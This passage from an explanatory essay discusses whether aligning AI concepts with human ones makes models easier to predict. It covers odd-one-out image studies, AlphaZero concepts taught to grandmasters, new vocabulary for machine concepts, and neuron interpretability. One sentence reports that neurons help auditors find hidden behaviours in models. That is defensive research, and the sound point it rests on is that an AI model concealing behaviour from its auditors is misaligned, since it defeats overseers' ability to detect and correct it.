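Models that learn from both language and pictures do not automatically acquire human categories. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well on the new judgments as the better vision models did before the extra training, though newer models may do better.

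### Are aligned models easier to predict?

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared an aligned model with an unaligned one on pictures where the two disagreed, and every participant agreed with the aligned model more often. The study did not ask anyone to predict what a model would choose. But a person who assumed the models would choose as they did would therefore have predicted the aligned one better on those pictures.

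The benefit depends on whose choices people project. Take an aligned model that picks the majority's answer 68% of the time. Someone who knows what most people would choose will predict it correctly 68% of the time. Someone who relies on their own choice, and agrees with the majority 62% of the time, will do worse. If the person and the model depart from the majority independently, and are equally likely to pick either of the other two pictures, they will make the same choice with probability

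0.62 × 0.68 + 0.38 × 0.32 × 0.5 ≈ 0.48

For a model that matches the majority only 36% of the time, the figure is about 0.34, hardly better than guessing. The real figures are probably somewhat higher, because some sets of pictures are easy for both people and models. Alignment would make self-projection more accurate, but this person would still be wrong about half the time on these deliberately varied pictures.

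Popowski and colleagues' experiment with social media posts gives more direct support, because people predicted an algorithm's rankings well only when they shared its concept. But the experiment compared different algorithms, which may also have differed in other ways. Neither study shows that bringing one model's representation closer to people's makes that model easier to predict.

To test this, researchers could ask people to predict a vision model's responses before and after alignment, without telling them which version they were seeing. The test should include pictures on which the aligned model still differs from people. Participants who do better with the aligned model overall, but no better on those pictures, are probably still projecting.

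### Learning concepts from a chess program

AlphaZero became a far stronger chess player than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and to teach them to grandmasters.

When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues assumed that it prefers one line of play to another because the better line contains more of some concept. They looked for a vector, *v*, that represents this concept inside the network:

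minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t at every step *t*

Here z⁺_t is the network's internal vector for a position in the line AlphaZero chose, and z⁻_t is the vector for a position in a line it rejected. Multiplying either by *v* gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*, keeps the concept as simple as possible. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.

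This produced a great many candidates. To find which were teachable, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then tested it on new positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also discarded concepts that they could reconstruct just as well from human games as from AlphaZero's, which removed 27.1% of those left. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages.

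Four of the world's top grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and finally attempted new ones based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's analysis | Afterwards |
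|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a good square. In AlphaZero's solution, the bishop first went to a different square to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, then retreated to the good square. With the pawn there, the opponent's king would be weaker many moves later. The grandmaster at first missed all four puzzles based on this concept, but later solved two of the four new ones.

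All four players improved, though one did so by only one puzzle. Schut and colleagues describe no control group that attempted both sets without seeing AlphaZero's analysis, so the players may have improved because the second set was easier. They could also have learned a behavioural rule, such as "look for a quiet move that seems unnatural", instead of the particular concept. Researchers could use the concept vectors for a better test by showing a player pairs of new positions, asking which position in each pair contains more of the concept, and comparing the answers with the scores that *v* gives.

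The experiment may also understate how well the players could predict AlphaZero, because their task was to find the best move. In the second set of puzzles, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. They might have given its move if asked what AlphaZero would play.

Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero often uses familiar ideas but prioritises them differently. Human players learn to control the centre, develop their pieces and protect the king, and these principles influence what they look for in a position. AlphaZero seems to ignore them more readily. An observer might therefore share all of the machine's categories and still mispredict its moves by misjudging which category matters most.

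Grandmasters are unusually good at learning from a few chess positions, and they had a strong reason to try. Few people would put as much effort into understanding a delivery robot.

### New words for machine concepts

Some machine concepts may have no human name. Schut and colleagues recognised that teaching such concepts might require new language, but grandmasters could learn from examples without it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, proposes coining new words for machine concepts.

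The office staff could use the word "blot" for anything the delivery robot's software puts in the same category as a shadow. Someone who knows that this includes black mats could then warn a colleague about a blot by the lift without explaining how the robot's camera works.

But a new word is only useful if people learn what it covers. A colleague who has heard "blot" only when the robot stops at a shadow is in the same position as Quine's linguist. They might take it to mean "shadow" and be surprised when the robot stops at a mat. To learn the word, they would need to see examples on both sides of the category's boundary, such as a black mat that stops the robot and a dark grey one that doesn't.

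### Repairing a mismatch during a task

People also discover mismatched concepts while working with an AI system. The main example in *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) is a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The system produces bright colours and cartoons, but the person had imagined bold shapes and less text. If the person replies "make it less childish", the system may change the colours and leave all the text.

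The framework treats each side's interpretation as a "conceptual frame". A frame contains the attributes that seem relevant, their preferred values, the relations and constraints between them, and their priorities. In the poster example, the system's frame includes colour, lettering and imagery but leaves out the amount of text. If the system displayed this frame, the person could add the missing attribute directly instead of trying one prompt after another. They could also change the whole frame, for instance by asking for something more like a children's museum poster than a birthday invitation. Subramonyam and colleagues call such steps "alignment moves" and call a structured series of them an "alignment game".

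They developed the framework from earlier research, an analysis of existing interfaces and more than 200 hours of discussion. They illustrate it with examples from teaching materials, creative coding and essay writing, and present it as a theoretical contribution, not as the result of a user test. So we don't yet know whether people would find these moves worth the effort, or whether the moves would help them predict the system's next poster.

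A frame on the screen also might not match what happens inside the model. Subramonyam and colleagues define a frame as a working description of the system's interpretation and don't assume that it reveals the model's internal state. A person could still check the frame by changing one attribute and seeing whether the poster changes accordingly.

### More readable neurons

Recent research suggests that language models' internal categories may be easier to describe than researchers had thought. A neuron is a unit in the model that outputs a single number. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers had turned to more complicated ways of extracting concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative outputs are counted separately.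 In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model interpretable. The 90% estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron responded to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it made the model more likely to produce the word "John".

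Other groups have reached compatible results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons can describe a model's computations as sparsely as the more complicated features do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, wrote short descriptions of neurons that let another AI model distinguish, with 95% accuracy, passages that activate a neuron from random text.

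None of this gives an ordinary user a better picture of a chatbot, because the user sees only its replies. Even a user who could see the neurons would have many to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs to process each token with little loss of accuracy. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

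A clear label can also lead people to project their own categories onto a system's internal representation. The label "John" accurately describes a category containing both a hacking tool and a Gospel writer, but few people have such a category. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself". Someone who saw it labelled "home improvement" would not expect it to respond to "iy" alone.

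Specialists are likely to benefit first. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models whose internals are public. Designers might eventually use neurons to show people which categories a model has applied to a request, but they would need to test whether doing so improves people's predictions.

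### When human categories are the wrong ones

Making a machine more human could make it perform worse. AlphaZero seems to be strong partly because it can depart from human principles, and Rane and colleagues accept that unfamiliar solutions can be valuable when people want discoveries. Their example is AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go with the help of a move that the champion said no human would have made.

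AligNet, by contrast, improved most of the models' scores. But the models were sorting pictures into categories that people had defined, such as types of flower or breeds of pet, so a more humanlike representation was likely to help. Human categories have no such advantage in chess, where the rules alone determine who wins. How much alignment hurts performance therefore probably depends on whether people's categories define success at the task. Someone searching a photo library for camouflaged animals might prefer the original network, which grouped the lizard with the leaf.

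Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that perfect alignment is always desirable, because human judgments contain mistakes and contradictions. Judgments may also differ between individuals and cultures, so a model that fits one group's categories could be harder for another group to predict.

The other danger is that people who see some similarity will assume more. A person asked about camouflage would regroup the lizard with the leaf, but the aligned models do not account for context when they judge similarity. A user who has watched one of these models sort hundreds of animals sensibly might expect it to regroup the lizard too. In He and colleagues' model of delegation, a better-aligned AI can leave users worse off for a related reason, by encouraging them to rely on it too soon.

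Dreyfuss and Raux found some evidence that apparent humanness has this effect. Their participants relied entirely on an AI more often when it had a human name and logo. But the study varied only the AI's presentation, so it doesn't show how people respond when an AI's categories are more human. Developers who align a model could limit the risk by showing users examples where it still differs from people. The odd-one-out tests already identify such examples.
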